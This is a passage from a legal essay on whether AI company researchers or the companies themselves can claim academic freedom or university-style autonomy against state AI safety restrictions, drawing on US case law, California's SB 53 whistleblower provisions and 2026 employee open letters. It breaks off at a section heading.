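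This time five of the nine justices ruled for the teachers. Justice William Brennan found the state's ban on "treasonable or seditious" words too vague for anyone to know what it covered. He also held that New York could not dismiss people merely for belonging to the Communist Party. He called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment" and said it was valuable "to all of us and not merely to the teachers concerned".

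In *Keyishian*, individual teachers won against opponents who included the officials running their university, so the case is a better precedent for an individual right than *Sweezy*. But the Constitution protects people who are not teachers from vague laws and guilt by association too, so Brennan did not need a separate academic right to decide the case. He was also writing about classrooms, not laboratories.

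In *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000) the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states, reached the opposite conclusion. Virginia had barred state employees from viewing sexually explicit material on state computers unless the head of their agency approved it for a research project. Six professors at public universities argued that this violated their academic freedom. The majority ruled that any such right "inheres in the University, not in individual professors". On this reading, a professor at a state university has no academic freedom right of her own to assert against the state, because only the university, itself a state body, holds that right. The majority conceded that refusing permission for a particular project might raise constitutional questions, but the professors were not challenging such a refusal.

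Chief Judge Harvie Wilkinson agreed that the law could stand but objected to the majority's reasoning. He wrote that professors are not "state mouthpieces", because universities hire them to inquire and to speak mainly for themselves. The majority had relied partly on Byrne's 1989 article, and Byrne replied in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that the decision was "profoundly wrong" and that he was "sickened" by the use of his work. He had wanted autonomy to keep the state away from scholarship. Rabban also thought the majority had misread the cases and the commentary. The AAUP counts at least six federal appeals courts that recognise a professor's own right, and two of them, the First and Seventh Circuits, have extended it to research. The AAUP is not neutral, but its count suggests that the Fourth Circuit was alone in its view.

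### Speech as part of the job

For much of American history, the Constitution protected public employees from their employers no more than it protected private employees. Finkin (2025), in *Non-Disciplinary Professorial Speech*, quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, who wrote that a policeman had a right to talk politics but "no constitutional right to be a policeman". In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled for Marvin Pickering, a teacher whose school board had dismissed him over a letter to a newspaper. Since then, judges have asked whether a public employee spoke on a matter of public concern and, if so, have weighed that speech against the government's interest in providing services efficiently.

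In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment does not shield public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, had written a memo questioning the truth of a sheriff's deputy's affidavit and said his superiors had punished him for it. The rule could leave professors without First Amendment protection for their writing and teaching, since these are their official duties. Justice David Souter raised this danger in dissent, and Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, declined to decide whether the rule covered scholarship and teaching.

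Appeals courts have since split. The Ninth Circuit exempted scholarship and teaching from *Garcetti* in *Demers v. Austin* (2014), which concerned a communications professor's plan to reorganise his school. The Second and Sixth Circuits agree, as did the Fourth in 2011, despite *Urofsky*. But in 2008 the Seventh Circuit applied *Garcetti* to an engineering professor who complained about his university's plans for a National Science Foundation grant. The Third Circuit applied it the next year to a professor who helped a student in a disciplinary hearing. Part of the disagreement is about where scholarship stops and administration starts, and a scientist who depends on grants may find that what she says about them counts as administration and is unprotected.

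Even under the exemption, a professor with a constitutional claim can lose, and may have little say over the research direction the employer prefers. John Heim, a Keynesian economist at the State University of New York at Albany, sued when his department preferred candidates who used a different kind of model. In *Heim v. Daniel* (2023), the Second Circuit agreed that *Garcetti* did not govern his scholarship, but held that the university's interest in deciding which methods to hire for outweighed Heim's.

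### Dow Chemical and the unfinished studies

Appeals courts have rarely considered whether academic freedom covers experiments. The Seventh Circuit did so in 1982, in a case where a company was trying to get scholars' data.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was considering whether to cancel the registration of certain herbicides that Dow Chemical made. At the University of Wisconsin, James Allen and John Van Miller were feeding rhesus monkeys a toxic dioxin, TCDD, at doses from 5 to 500 parts per trillion. The EPA had relied partly on the 500-part study when it suspended some uses of the herbicides. Dow wanted all the notes, working papers and raw data from the studies at 25 and 5 parts, which were far from finished. An administrative judge issued subpoenas for this material over the objection of the EPA's lawyers, but a federal trial judge refused to enforce them.

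Fairchild (1982), in *The Dow Chemical Company v. Allen*, upheld that refusal for the Seventh Circuit. Most of the opinion compares what Dow would gain with what the researchers would lose. The 25-part study had to run for at least five years before anyone could say whether the dose was harmless, so the data were of little use yet. The researchers swore, and Dow did not dispute, that early disclosure would make the work unpublishable and damage their careers. Fairchild added that the First Amendment protects "the scholar in the laboratory" as readily as the teacher in the classroom. The government would need a strong interest to intrude on research and would have to limit the intrusion carefully.

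In a separate opinion in *The Dow Chemical Company v. Allen*, another judge saw no real need to rule on academic freedom and thought the record too thin to do so. The burden on the researchers was enough to decide the case, so later judges can treat the constitutional passage as nonbinding.

In 1998 the First Circuit reached a similar result in *Cusumano v. Microsoft*. Microsoft had subpoenaed interviews that two professors, one at MIT and one at Harvard, recorded with employees of its rival Netscape for a book. The court refused to make the professors hand them over, and gave academic researchers protection comparable to a journalist's. The protection applied even though both universities are private, because a court that enforces a subpoena is part of the government.

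In both cases, academic freedom protected scholars from a company that wanted to use their work for its own purposes. Neither company employed the researchers or claimed academic freedom for itself.

### When the university overrules the professor

Robert Brown, a tenured professor at California University of Pennsylvania, a public institution, gave an F to a student who had attended three of fifteen classes. The university's president told him to change the grade to an incomplete, Brown refused, and the president suspended him from teaching the class. Brown sued, claiming that the First Amendment protected the grade he had given. The president could argue that the university was free to decide how it teaches.

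The university's president won *Brown v. Armenti* (2001). Judge Carol Mansmann, writing for the Third Circuit, held that grading is part of teaching and that the university decides how its courses are taught. The Sixth Circuit had given professors more protection in *Parate v. Isibor* (1989). It held that a dean could not force an engineering professor to change a grade, because a grade is a message from the professor to the student. But it also held that the university could change the grade itself, so the student ends up with the same grade under either ruling.

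On the scholars' view, Mansmann gave too much weight to the president's rank. The justices in *Ewing* had deferred to a faculty that had studied a student's record, and a president who wants a different grade is not exercising a discipline's judgment just because he runs the university. Defenders of the institutional right reply that judges would then have to grade coursework. That worry seems overstated, since a judge could ask who made the decision and on what grounds without deciding whether the F was fair. A research manager who blocks a paper because it might embarrass the company is in much the same position as the president, except that the company is private and the researcher cannot bring Brown's lawsuit.

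### What the researcher has against the company

A researcher at a private lab is in roughly the same position as a professor in 1915. The First Amendment then "had no bite", as Finkin puts it, and employers could dismiss people for their opinions unless a contract or statute prevented it. Professors of that generation sought promises from their employers, and a lab's staff could do the same. Philip Lee, in *A Contract Theory of Academic Freedom* (2015), criticises courts for treating professors' claims as ordinary public-employee cases and looks to contract law instead. McAdams succeeded with a contract claim against a private university, but a contract protects only what the employer has agreed to.

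AI companies have tended to use contracts to keep people quiet. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law offered him little protection. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

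Courts use academic custom to fill gaps in a professor's contract. In *Greene v. Howard University* (1969), a federal appeals court said that judges should read academic contracts by the norms of "a community of scholars", since commercial readings do not always suit them. The same reasoning works against a lab researcher, whose contract is commercial and whose industry is one where employers customarily vet papers. She might have a stronger claim if her lab had let its staff publish freely for years. As Euben notes, the Supreme Court accepted in 1972 that a college's unwritten practices could amount to a tenure system, and it compared them to the common law of an industry. But that case was about job security at a public college, and a company can usually end a practice by announcing a new policy.

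Whistleblower law gives researchers more protection. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who tells a government agency or a superior about what she reasonably believes is a violation of law. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, goes further for some staff. According to FindLaw's text of the law, a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. She can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate.

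Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

The definitions narrow these protections. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", as FindLaw quotes the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. Contractors do not qualify, though labs often hire them to test models. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than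 $1 billion in damage, and if it involves certain kinds of harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes control. As LawAI observes, the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, while New York protects reports of significant danger to even one person. The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for a developer with revenue above $500 million, though a successful lawsuit could cost it more.

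Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* objects that the law relies on an ill-defined group of employees to report specific dangers that the company itself has no duty to report. The critics have a point, but SB 53 also helps staff outside that group. It bars large developers from publishing materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so any employee who spots one can now report it as a violation of law under the older statute.

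Devin Kim's lawsuit shows how much depends on that older rule. xAI fired Kim, an engineer in a leadership role, in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he sued under California law in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. His complaint alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". It was probably worded this way because section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking, not reports of danger as such.

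In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill in Congress. It would protect AI employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. Congress had passed neither by August, when Sayidali and colleagues were writing.

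All these laws protect warnings, which are only a small part of what academic freedom covers. A professor can choose a question, run the study and publish the answer in a journal. A covered employee at a California lab can take an alarming test result to the attorney general, but SB 53 gives her no right to publish it, or to run the test in the first place if her manager wants her to work on something else.

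### What the researcher has against the state

A lab's researcher starts in a stronger position against the government than a professor at a public university. The state is not her employer, so neither the *Pickering* balance nor the *Garcetti* rule applies to her. If a legislature forbade her to publish a paper on how language models plan ahead, she could invoke the ordinary rules against content-based laws and prior restraints, as anyone could. Much of the protection that academic freedom gives public professors restores what they lose by working for the state, and she already has that protection.

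Academic freedom might add some protection before publication, while a company researcher is running experiments or has results she isn't ready to share. If a regulator demanded her half-finished tests of a new model, she could cite *Dow*, which protects scholars from having to disclose incomplete work. But the comparison is not close. The EPA's own lawyers opposed Dow Chemical's subpoenas, while the regulator here would be requesting the data to do its job. Allen and Van Miller also stood to lose their chance to publish, and a company may never have intended to publish its tests.

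She would also have to show that she counts as a scholar. The 1940 Statement covers only investigators attached to academic institutions. Post's theory could cover more people, because it depends on whether the work is held to a discipline's standards, and many lab researchers send papers to the same peer-reviewed conferences as professors. The theory fits those papers better than a training run that managers ordered for the next product. No appeals court appears to have extended academic freedom to a researcher in industry.

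Even if she had the right, it would not be absolute. William Van Alstyne, who wrote one of the standard histories of academic freedom in the Supreme Court, imagined a psychology professor who falsely shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre to see how people react. The professor would still be responsible for the injuries, even if he learned something about panic.

### Whether the company can plead its researchers' rights

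A company whose own rights are too weak might try to assert its researchers' rights instead. Federal courts normally let people assert only their own rights. They make an exception, known as third-party standing, for a party that has itself been injured, has a close relationship with the person whose right it asserts, and can show that something hinders that person from suing. In *Kowalski v. Tesmer* (2004), the Supreme Court held that lawyers could not assert the rights of future clients, because they had no relationship with those clients yet.

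Courts are more lenient when the state enforces a law directly against the party suing and someone else loses a right as a result. *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) is a helpful precedent for a company. Oregon had required most children to attend public schools. An order of nuns and a for-profit military academy, both of which ran private schools, persuaded the Supreme Court to block the law, relying largely on parents' right to choose a school. An AI company could similarly argue that a licensing law binds the company but stops its researchers from investigating what they want to know.

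Oregon's private schools wanted the same thing as the parents who chose them, but a lab and its staff may not. In *Elk Grove v. Newdow* (2004), a father challenged the recital of the Pledge of Allegiance at his daughter's school. The girl's mother, who had the final say over her upbringing, did not want the lawsuit. The Court ruled that he could not bring it, partly because his interests and his daughter's were "potentially in conflict". A lab that blocks its researchers' papers would face the same objection if it sued to assert their rights. Harvard's professors sued for themselves through the AAUP, and a lab would struggle to show what hinders its researchers from doing the same, since the most likely obstacle is a confidentiality agreement that the company wrote.

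A company could fairly reply that its researchers keep their rights against the state even if it can veto their work. An editor can reject a reporter's story for any reason, and a law that banned the story would still violate the First Amendment. But the newspaper would win that case on its own freedom of the press, without relying on the reporter's. An AI company would need its researchers' academic freedom only where its own rights didn't protect it, and it would then be claiming a freedom that it does not let them exercise. If Mertz is right that an institution's special status comes from defending its scholars, such a company has no claim to that status. A lab that promised its staff in writing that they could choose projects and publish results would have a much better argument. No court seems to have decided the question.

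### The employees' letter

The researchers may also disagree with the company about whether the safety restriction is bad. On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day. According to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of them withheld their names.

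The letter is weak evidence of a rift between staff and management. It did not call for a slowdown at that point, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

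But a company's interests could come to differ from those of the signatories. Each company, they wrote, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A company might therefore fight a restriction that many of its own scientists, and perhaps its chief executive, think the industry needs. If it did so in the name of the scientists' academic freedom, it would be using their right to defeat a measure they had asked the government to prepare.

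Other episodes from 2026 show a plainer conflict. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

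Researchers do not all agree with one another. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites an estimate that the letter's signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. The figures are rough because the totals come from LinkedIn and include people who do no research. Mowshowitz also found SpaceX conspicuously missing from the list. SpaceX owns xAI, the lab that has sued two states over their AI laws. xAI's researchers may agree with those lawsuits, or they may have thought it unwise to sign the letter, and a judge could not tell which from the company's pleadings.

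## The case for extending university autonomy to corporate AI labs

A company that cannot easily rely on its researchers' academic freedom could claim a university's autonomy for itself. Nobody appears to have published that argument in full, but scholars have supplied most of its parts. They argue that academic freedom protects the production of knowledge, that universities are not the only bodies that produce it, and that judges should defer to some institutions because of the work they do. The argument for AI companies is a reconstruction from these ideas. Paul Horwitz, whose theory would help such a company most, does not extend it to businesses.

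### Whether autonomy follows the research

The argument is that if autonomy exists so that people can produce knowledge, whoever produces knowledge should have it. Moshman (2017), in *Academic Freedom as the Freedom to do Academic Work*, defines academic freedom by the activities it protects, which are teaching, learning and inquiry. He calls it a necessity of academic work "always and everywhere" and thinks institutions hold it as well as individuals, but he limits it to "institutions of education or research". He was writing about schools, colleges and libraries, but a company laboratory is an institution of research on any ordinary reading.

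Vicki Jackson, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, makes a more careful version of the argument in *Knowledge Institutions in Constitutional Democracies* (2021), which groups universities with newspapers, museums, government statistical offices and some charities. She defines a knowledge institution as a stable organisation, public or private, that has producing or spreading knowledge as a central purpose and follows the standards of a discipline in doing so. She thinks these institutions need some independence in applying those standards, which American law does not always give them. She adds that the same legal analysis need not apply to all of them.

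Neither author discusses AI companies, so what follows is a reconstruction of how the argument would apply to them. Suppose a university team and a company team run the same experiment on how a language model does arithmetic, and send their papers to the same conference. If the state banned the experiment, the public would lose the same knowledge whichever team was stopped. It seems arbitrary to protect one team's work and not the other's.

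Even some supporters of strict AI regulation accept part of this case. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour requiring government approval before a company releases a dangerous model, and think the state might need to classify some AI research as secret. They still conclude that the First Amendment protects AI research in universities and probably protects it in companies, though perhaps less strongly. Their argument about companies concerns speech and does not establish a company's right to govern itself.

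A company could also appeal to Jackson's view that a democracy needs many sources of knowledge, controlled by different people. The federal government could punish Harvard by cutting off its grants. A lab funded by revenue and investment is harder to punish in that way, so it might keep working on a question that the government wanted universities to drop. This is probably the best reason to want some research outside universities. But such a lab still depends on its investors, and only a few companies can afford large-scale AI research.

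The direct objection to the functional argument is that knowledge depends on how people produce it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that people trust academic findings because of shared practices such as peer review, open methods, organised scepticism and professional autonomy. These practices let outsiders challenge a result and require some independence from commercial as well as political power. Jackson similarly requires disciplinary standards. On this view, a company cannot claim the protection without adopting the practices that justified it.

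If so, the functional argument still supports autonomy for research outside the university, but only for research that is accountable to a discipline. That autonomy may also belong to someone other than the company. In *Intellectual Freedom in All Workplaces*, Gerson (2024) urges professors to defend respect for expertise in workplaces generally, arguing that bosses can learn from what their workers know. Her proposal would extend academic freedom to companies' employees.

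### How much of the research companies do

Chesterman and Loy write that companies have overtaken universities at the frontier of AI research because companies have the data, computing power and staff that the work now requires. As an example, they cite the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting protein structures.

The available figures mostly support the claim that AI research has shifted toward industry. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024*, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022 and 20% took jobs in universities, while the two shares were about equal in 2011. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that companies' share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90%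 of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry.

However, the same 2025 report found that universities still produced more of the most highly cited AI papers than companies did. For a claim to academic freedom, these papers matter more than the number of notable models, because a paper adds to what other researchers know, while a company can release a notable model and keep its methods secret.

Two results from 2026 give the company better evidence. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that solutions can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

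On November 24, OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, an operation that much of modern computing relies on. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Mathematicians had spent decades lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier explained in an article that month. For very large grids, doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, and no method can do better. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it independently.

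Any university would be proud of either result, and they show that companies do more than apply what professors discover. But mathematics is the easiest case for the company. A computer can check a proof line by line, so it doesn't matter whether the author had a financial interest in the answer. Outsiders have no such way to check a lab's finding that its own unreleased model is safe, so the author's independence matters a great deal there.

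The results are also an awkward basis for resisting safety restrictions, which apply to powerful models rather than theorems. A company would have to argue that limiting training limits discovery, because the model is the instrument of discovery. That is true but incomplete, since the same model may also write advertisements and malicious code.

An objector could accept all these facts and deny that they support a new right. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by four directors of the university's AI institute, attributes the shift to industry largely to money. The directors note that universities lack the computing power to train students for this work, and that Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages of $100 million or more. They want shared computing and data for universities, which would also help their own institute. Chesterman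 and Loy want universities to stop competing at the frontier and judge research independently, including research by companies. If either remedy is right, the shift is a reason to strengthen universities and gives companies no claim to university privileges. The factual step holds for frontier AI, but it shows only that restricting companies could deprive the public of some knowledge.

### Corporate form and profit

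Private universities are corporations too, and one of the earliest American victories for a college over a state government depended on its being a private corporation. This weakens the obvious objection to a company's claim, which is that a company is a business and a university isn't.

In 1815 the trustees of Dartmouth College dismissed its president, John Wheelock. The New Hampshire legislature took Wheelock's side, and in 1816 it renamed the college Dartmouth University, raised the number of trustees from 12 to 21 and gave state officials a say in choosing them. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's treasurer, who had joined the new body and kept the official seal and the account books. The state's highest court held that Dartmouth was a public institution, which the legislature could reorganise.

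The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). Chief Justice John Marshall held that Dartmouth was a private corporation and that its royal charter of 1769 was a contract. The Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts, so New Hampshire could not rewrite the charter. The college kept its independence because it was a corporation, which makes it hard to argue that a corporation cannot hold academic autonomy.

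The case gives a modern company little more than that. Marshall did not rely on academic freedom, and he stressed that Dartmouth was a charity whose donors had given money for education. Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a state could reserve the power to amend the charters it granted, and states later reserved that power routinely. The case was also won by trustees, the group from which the professors of 1915 wanted protection.

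If corporate form doesn't rule out institutional academic freedom, profit might. For-profit colleges are a good test because they do much the same work as other colleges but pay the surplus to investors. In *Alsides v. Brown Institute* (1999), students sued a for-profit trade school in Minnesota over the quality of its computer courses. The state's court of appeals refused to judge how well the school taught, as it would have refused for a nonprofit college, but it let the students sue over specific services the school had promised and not provided.

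In *Association of Private Sector Colleges and Universities v. Duncan* (2012), for-profit colleges argued that rules against misleading students violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals court rejected this argument because the rules covered false or misleading commercial speech, which the Constitution does not protect. The rules also applied to nonprofit colleges. In both this case and the previous one, the kind of decision or speech mattered more than whether the institution was run for profit.

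Colleges can also switch between nonprofit and for-profit status without changing their work. Grand Canyon University in Arizona was a nonprofit until investors took it over in 2004, and it became a nonprofit again in 2018, although the federal Education Department disputed the second change. It would be strange if its professors' judgment of an essay had deserved less respect while it was for-profit. Most newspapers are businesses too, and Jackson still counts a responsible press among her knowledge institutions.

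The best objection draws on the 1915 committee's idea of a proprietary school, which exists to serve whoever pays for it. The committee cared about the institution's purpose. A for-profit college can pay its investors and still let its teachers decide what counts as good work. It becomes proprietary in the committee's sense when it lets its investors' interests determine what the teachers may conclude.

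An AI company might answer that it has a public purpose too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's operating business. This legal form requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. But under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, not a researcher whose project the company cancels for commercial reasons. This step of the argument still holds, because neither corporate form nor profit can determine whether an institution qualifies for autonomy. Profit remains good evidence of what an institution is for, though, and a court could fairly ask the company for evidence of its public purpose.

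### Horwitz's First Amendment institutions

Paul Horwitz, a law professor at the University of Alabama, has the most developed theory of which institutions deserve autonomy. In *Universities as First Amendment Institutions*, he objects that American judges apply the same abstract rules to very different speakers. Legal categories group Harvard with Walmart because both are private, although Harvard has far more in common with the public University of Michigan. Horwitz wants judges to identify the institutions that matter most to public debate and defer to them within their own fields. His list includes universities, the press, religious associations and libraries.

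He describes three strengths of deference:

- In the weak form, judges respect a university's expertise when someone challenges its academic decisions, but give it no special exemption from general laws. Horwitz thinks this is close to current law.
- In the medium form, a university also gets a substantial right to resist government intrusion, as long as it follows the norms of academic life.
- In the strong form, most academic disputes would be outside the courts' reach altogether, much as internal church disputes about doctrine are now.

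Horwitz's own model resembles the medium form. A lab would need at least the medium form, because the weak form would not help it against a statute. It would also have to qualify as one of the institutions Horwitz's model covers, and no published author appears to have tested in detail whether a lab would. Horwitz developed the criteria in his 2013 book, *First Amendment Institutions*, which Kozel reviews at length in *Institutional Autonomy and Constitutional Structure* (2014).

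Corporate AI labs have some evidence that they meet the criterion of playing a central role in public discourse. Google and Meta released TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software libraries that much of the field came to use, and many people now put their questions to chatbots. But a telephone company carries more conversation than any university, and that does not make it a university. Jackson likewise writes that information technologies "are not equivalent to knowledge institutions". A lab's published research is better evidence, but Stanford HAI complains that companies increasingly prefer blog posts and product launches to peer-reviewed papers. A lab that publishes regularly could meet the criterion, though its chatbot would not be enough.

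**A foundation of common life.** Horwitz also requires that an institution be essential to people's lives as citizens. According to Kozel, Horwitz excludes business corporations on this ground because they are relevant to public discourse but not "fundamental" to its "infrastructure". An AI company could reply that newspapers are business corporations and still qualify, so Horwitz must be judging by role. That is a fair reply, but the company would still have to prove its own role. Citizens have long relied on newspapers to find out what their government is doing. AI systems may come to matter as much, but dependence alone is a poor argument for autonomy, since people also depend on electricity companies, which governments regulate heavily.

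To claim a university's autonomy, an AI lab would have to be recognisable as a distinct institution. Universities are easy to recognise, and Horwitz remarks that it is hard "to pose as an entire university". He admits that the press is harder to define. AI labs are harder to define than either. Google DeepMind belongs to an advertising and software company, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, a rocket company. OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to identify, but their research and their products use the same models. If a judge couldn't tell which parts of a company were the lab, the rest of the company could claim the lab's protection. A separate research institute with its own staff and budget would meet the requirement, but most existing labs would struggle to.

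Horwitz's theory relies most on the criterion of self-regulation by settled norms, because an institution's own rules are supposed to replace the state's. He describes professors as constrained by their discipline's standards of method, by general scholarly rules on matters such as plagiarism and peer review, and by their university's own procedures. Academics developed these norms over more than a century, and no single university can repeal them.

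Company researchers share some of these constraints. They review one another's papers and care about credit. The Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute over credit of a kind familiar in academia. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denied having seen the work. The dispute shows that a norm of attribution exists, but OpenAI has no body of independent colleagues who can investigate such a complaint and hold the company to their findings.

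Labs also have written safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are their best evidence of self-regulation on safety. But each company writes its own policy and can rewrite it, and both had reached a second version by May 2025, less than two years after the first. Mark and Scher think the policies could be templates for government safety tests, but that wouldn't show that labs don't need a regulator. On present evidence, labs fail this criterion.

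Horwitz limits autonomy to "genuinely academic decisions", so even a lab that met all four criteria would get deference only for those. He uses college sports to illustrate what falls outside this limit. The Supreme Court has applied antitrust law to the televising of college football without treating it as part of the university's academic mission. By the same reasoning, which is again a reconstruction, a lab could get deference for its choice of hypothesis but not for its subscription prices.

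Another of his examples shows how an institution could prove that its decision was academic. Boston University refused to let students with learning disabilities skip its foreign-language requirement, and they sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act. In *Guckenberger v. Boston University*, a federal court at first refused to accept the university's position because nobody there had seriously considered whether changing the requirement would damage the degree. The university then considered the question, and in 1998 the court deferred to its conclusion, even though other universities might have disagreed. A lab that claimed a training run as research would need a similar record in which scientists gave scientific reasons, and a launch schedule would be evidence against its claim.

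Kozel raises a more basic difficulty that also applies to universities. A theory that gives private institutions a share of power against the government needs a source in the Constitution, and he finds that Horwitz gives that source relatively little attention. University lawyers can at least cite the line of cases that began with *Sweezy*. A company's lawyers would be asking judges to adopt a contested theory and then extend it to a kind of institution that Horwitz left out. His theory therefore shows what a lab would have to become to qualify, but today's labs could make little use of it in court.

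### Drug, chemical and tobacco companies

Many other industries run research laboratories. If an AI company can claim autonomy because it produces knowledge, a drug company could use the same argument to resist having to prove a medicine safe before selling it. Dow Chemical, which once tried to obtain unfinished data from university scientists, could refuse on the same grounds to give regulators its own data.

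The tobacco industry best illustrates the danger of granting autonomy to a company rather than to its researchers. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, who worked for Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company made them withdraw a paper on the finding and closed their laboratory in 1984. Their work was real science, done to the standards of their discipline. A right of autonomy held by Philip Morris would have helped the company keep their data from regulators without protecting the two researchers.

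The argument that AI companies deserve university autonomy because their product is itself a source of knowledge is weak. Drug trials also produce knowledge, and that does not exempt the drugs from regulation.

A better reply is to accept that the rule has to be the same for every industry. Judges can use Jackson's criteria to decide which institutions qualify, if they apply them strictly. In one place she asks only that knowledge be "one of" an institution's central purposes, and in another she calls it the "principal purpose". A drug company with a large research budget might qualify under the looser wording, which would bear out critics' fears of a slippery slope. The stricter wording excludes any company that does research in order to sell something, whether cigarettes or AI models.

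An unusual corporate laboratory could qualify for autonomy even under the stricter rule. Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, let many of its scientists pursue basic questions and publish the answers, and three of them shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to the transistor. An AI company could set up a similar institute, where scientists choose their own questions and colleagues judge the results. The institute would have a serious claim to autonomy over its research, but that claim would not extend to the division that turned the results into products.

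## The case against: company control of publication and research direction

Corporate AI labs usually decide what their researchers work on and can stop them from publishing. The main argument against giving such a lab a university's autonomy is that it doesn't give its researchers the freedom that justifies that autonomy. University scholars choose their own questions and publish the answers for other scholars to attack, and the state stays out because officials would do that job worse. If a lab's managers choose the questions and vet the answers, a court that kept the state out would be protecting the judgment of managers. This argument would not apply to an institute run like Bell Labs.

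The 1915 committee and Mertz both reasoned this way about universities. But reciprocity is not a general rule of constitutional law. A newspaper can reject its reporters' stories and still have free speech rights, and a lab that wants only ordinary free speech likewise owes its researchers nothing in return. The argument applies when a company asks for more protection than other speakers get, because the way scholars work was the reason for the extra protection. Judges do not currently use the argument as a test, but it gives them a reason to refuse to extend the right.

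Whether the argument succeeds against a particular lab depends on how much the company controls research direction and publication, which can vary separately. A lab that directed its researchers closely but published everything would give the public knowledge that anyone could check, though only on subjects the company had chosen. If a lab let its researchers direct their own work but published nothing, the scientists would enjoy working there, but their research would be of little use to anyone else.

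### What it costs to direct a scientist

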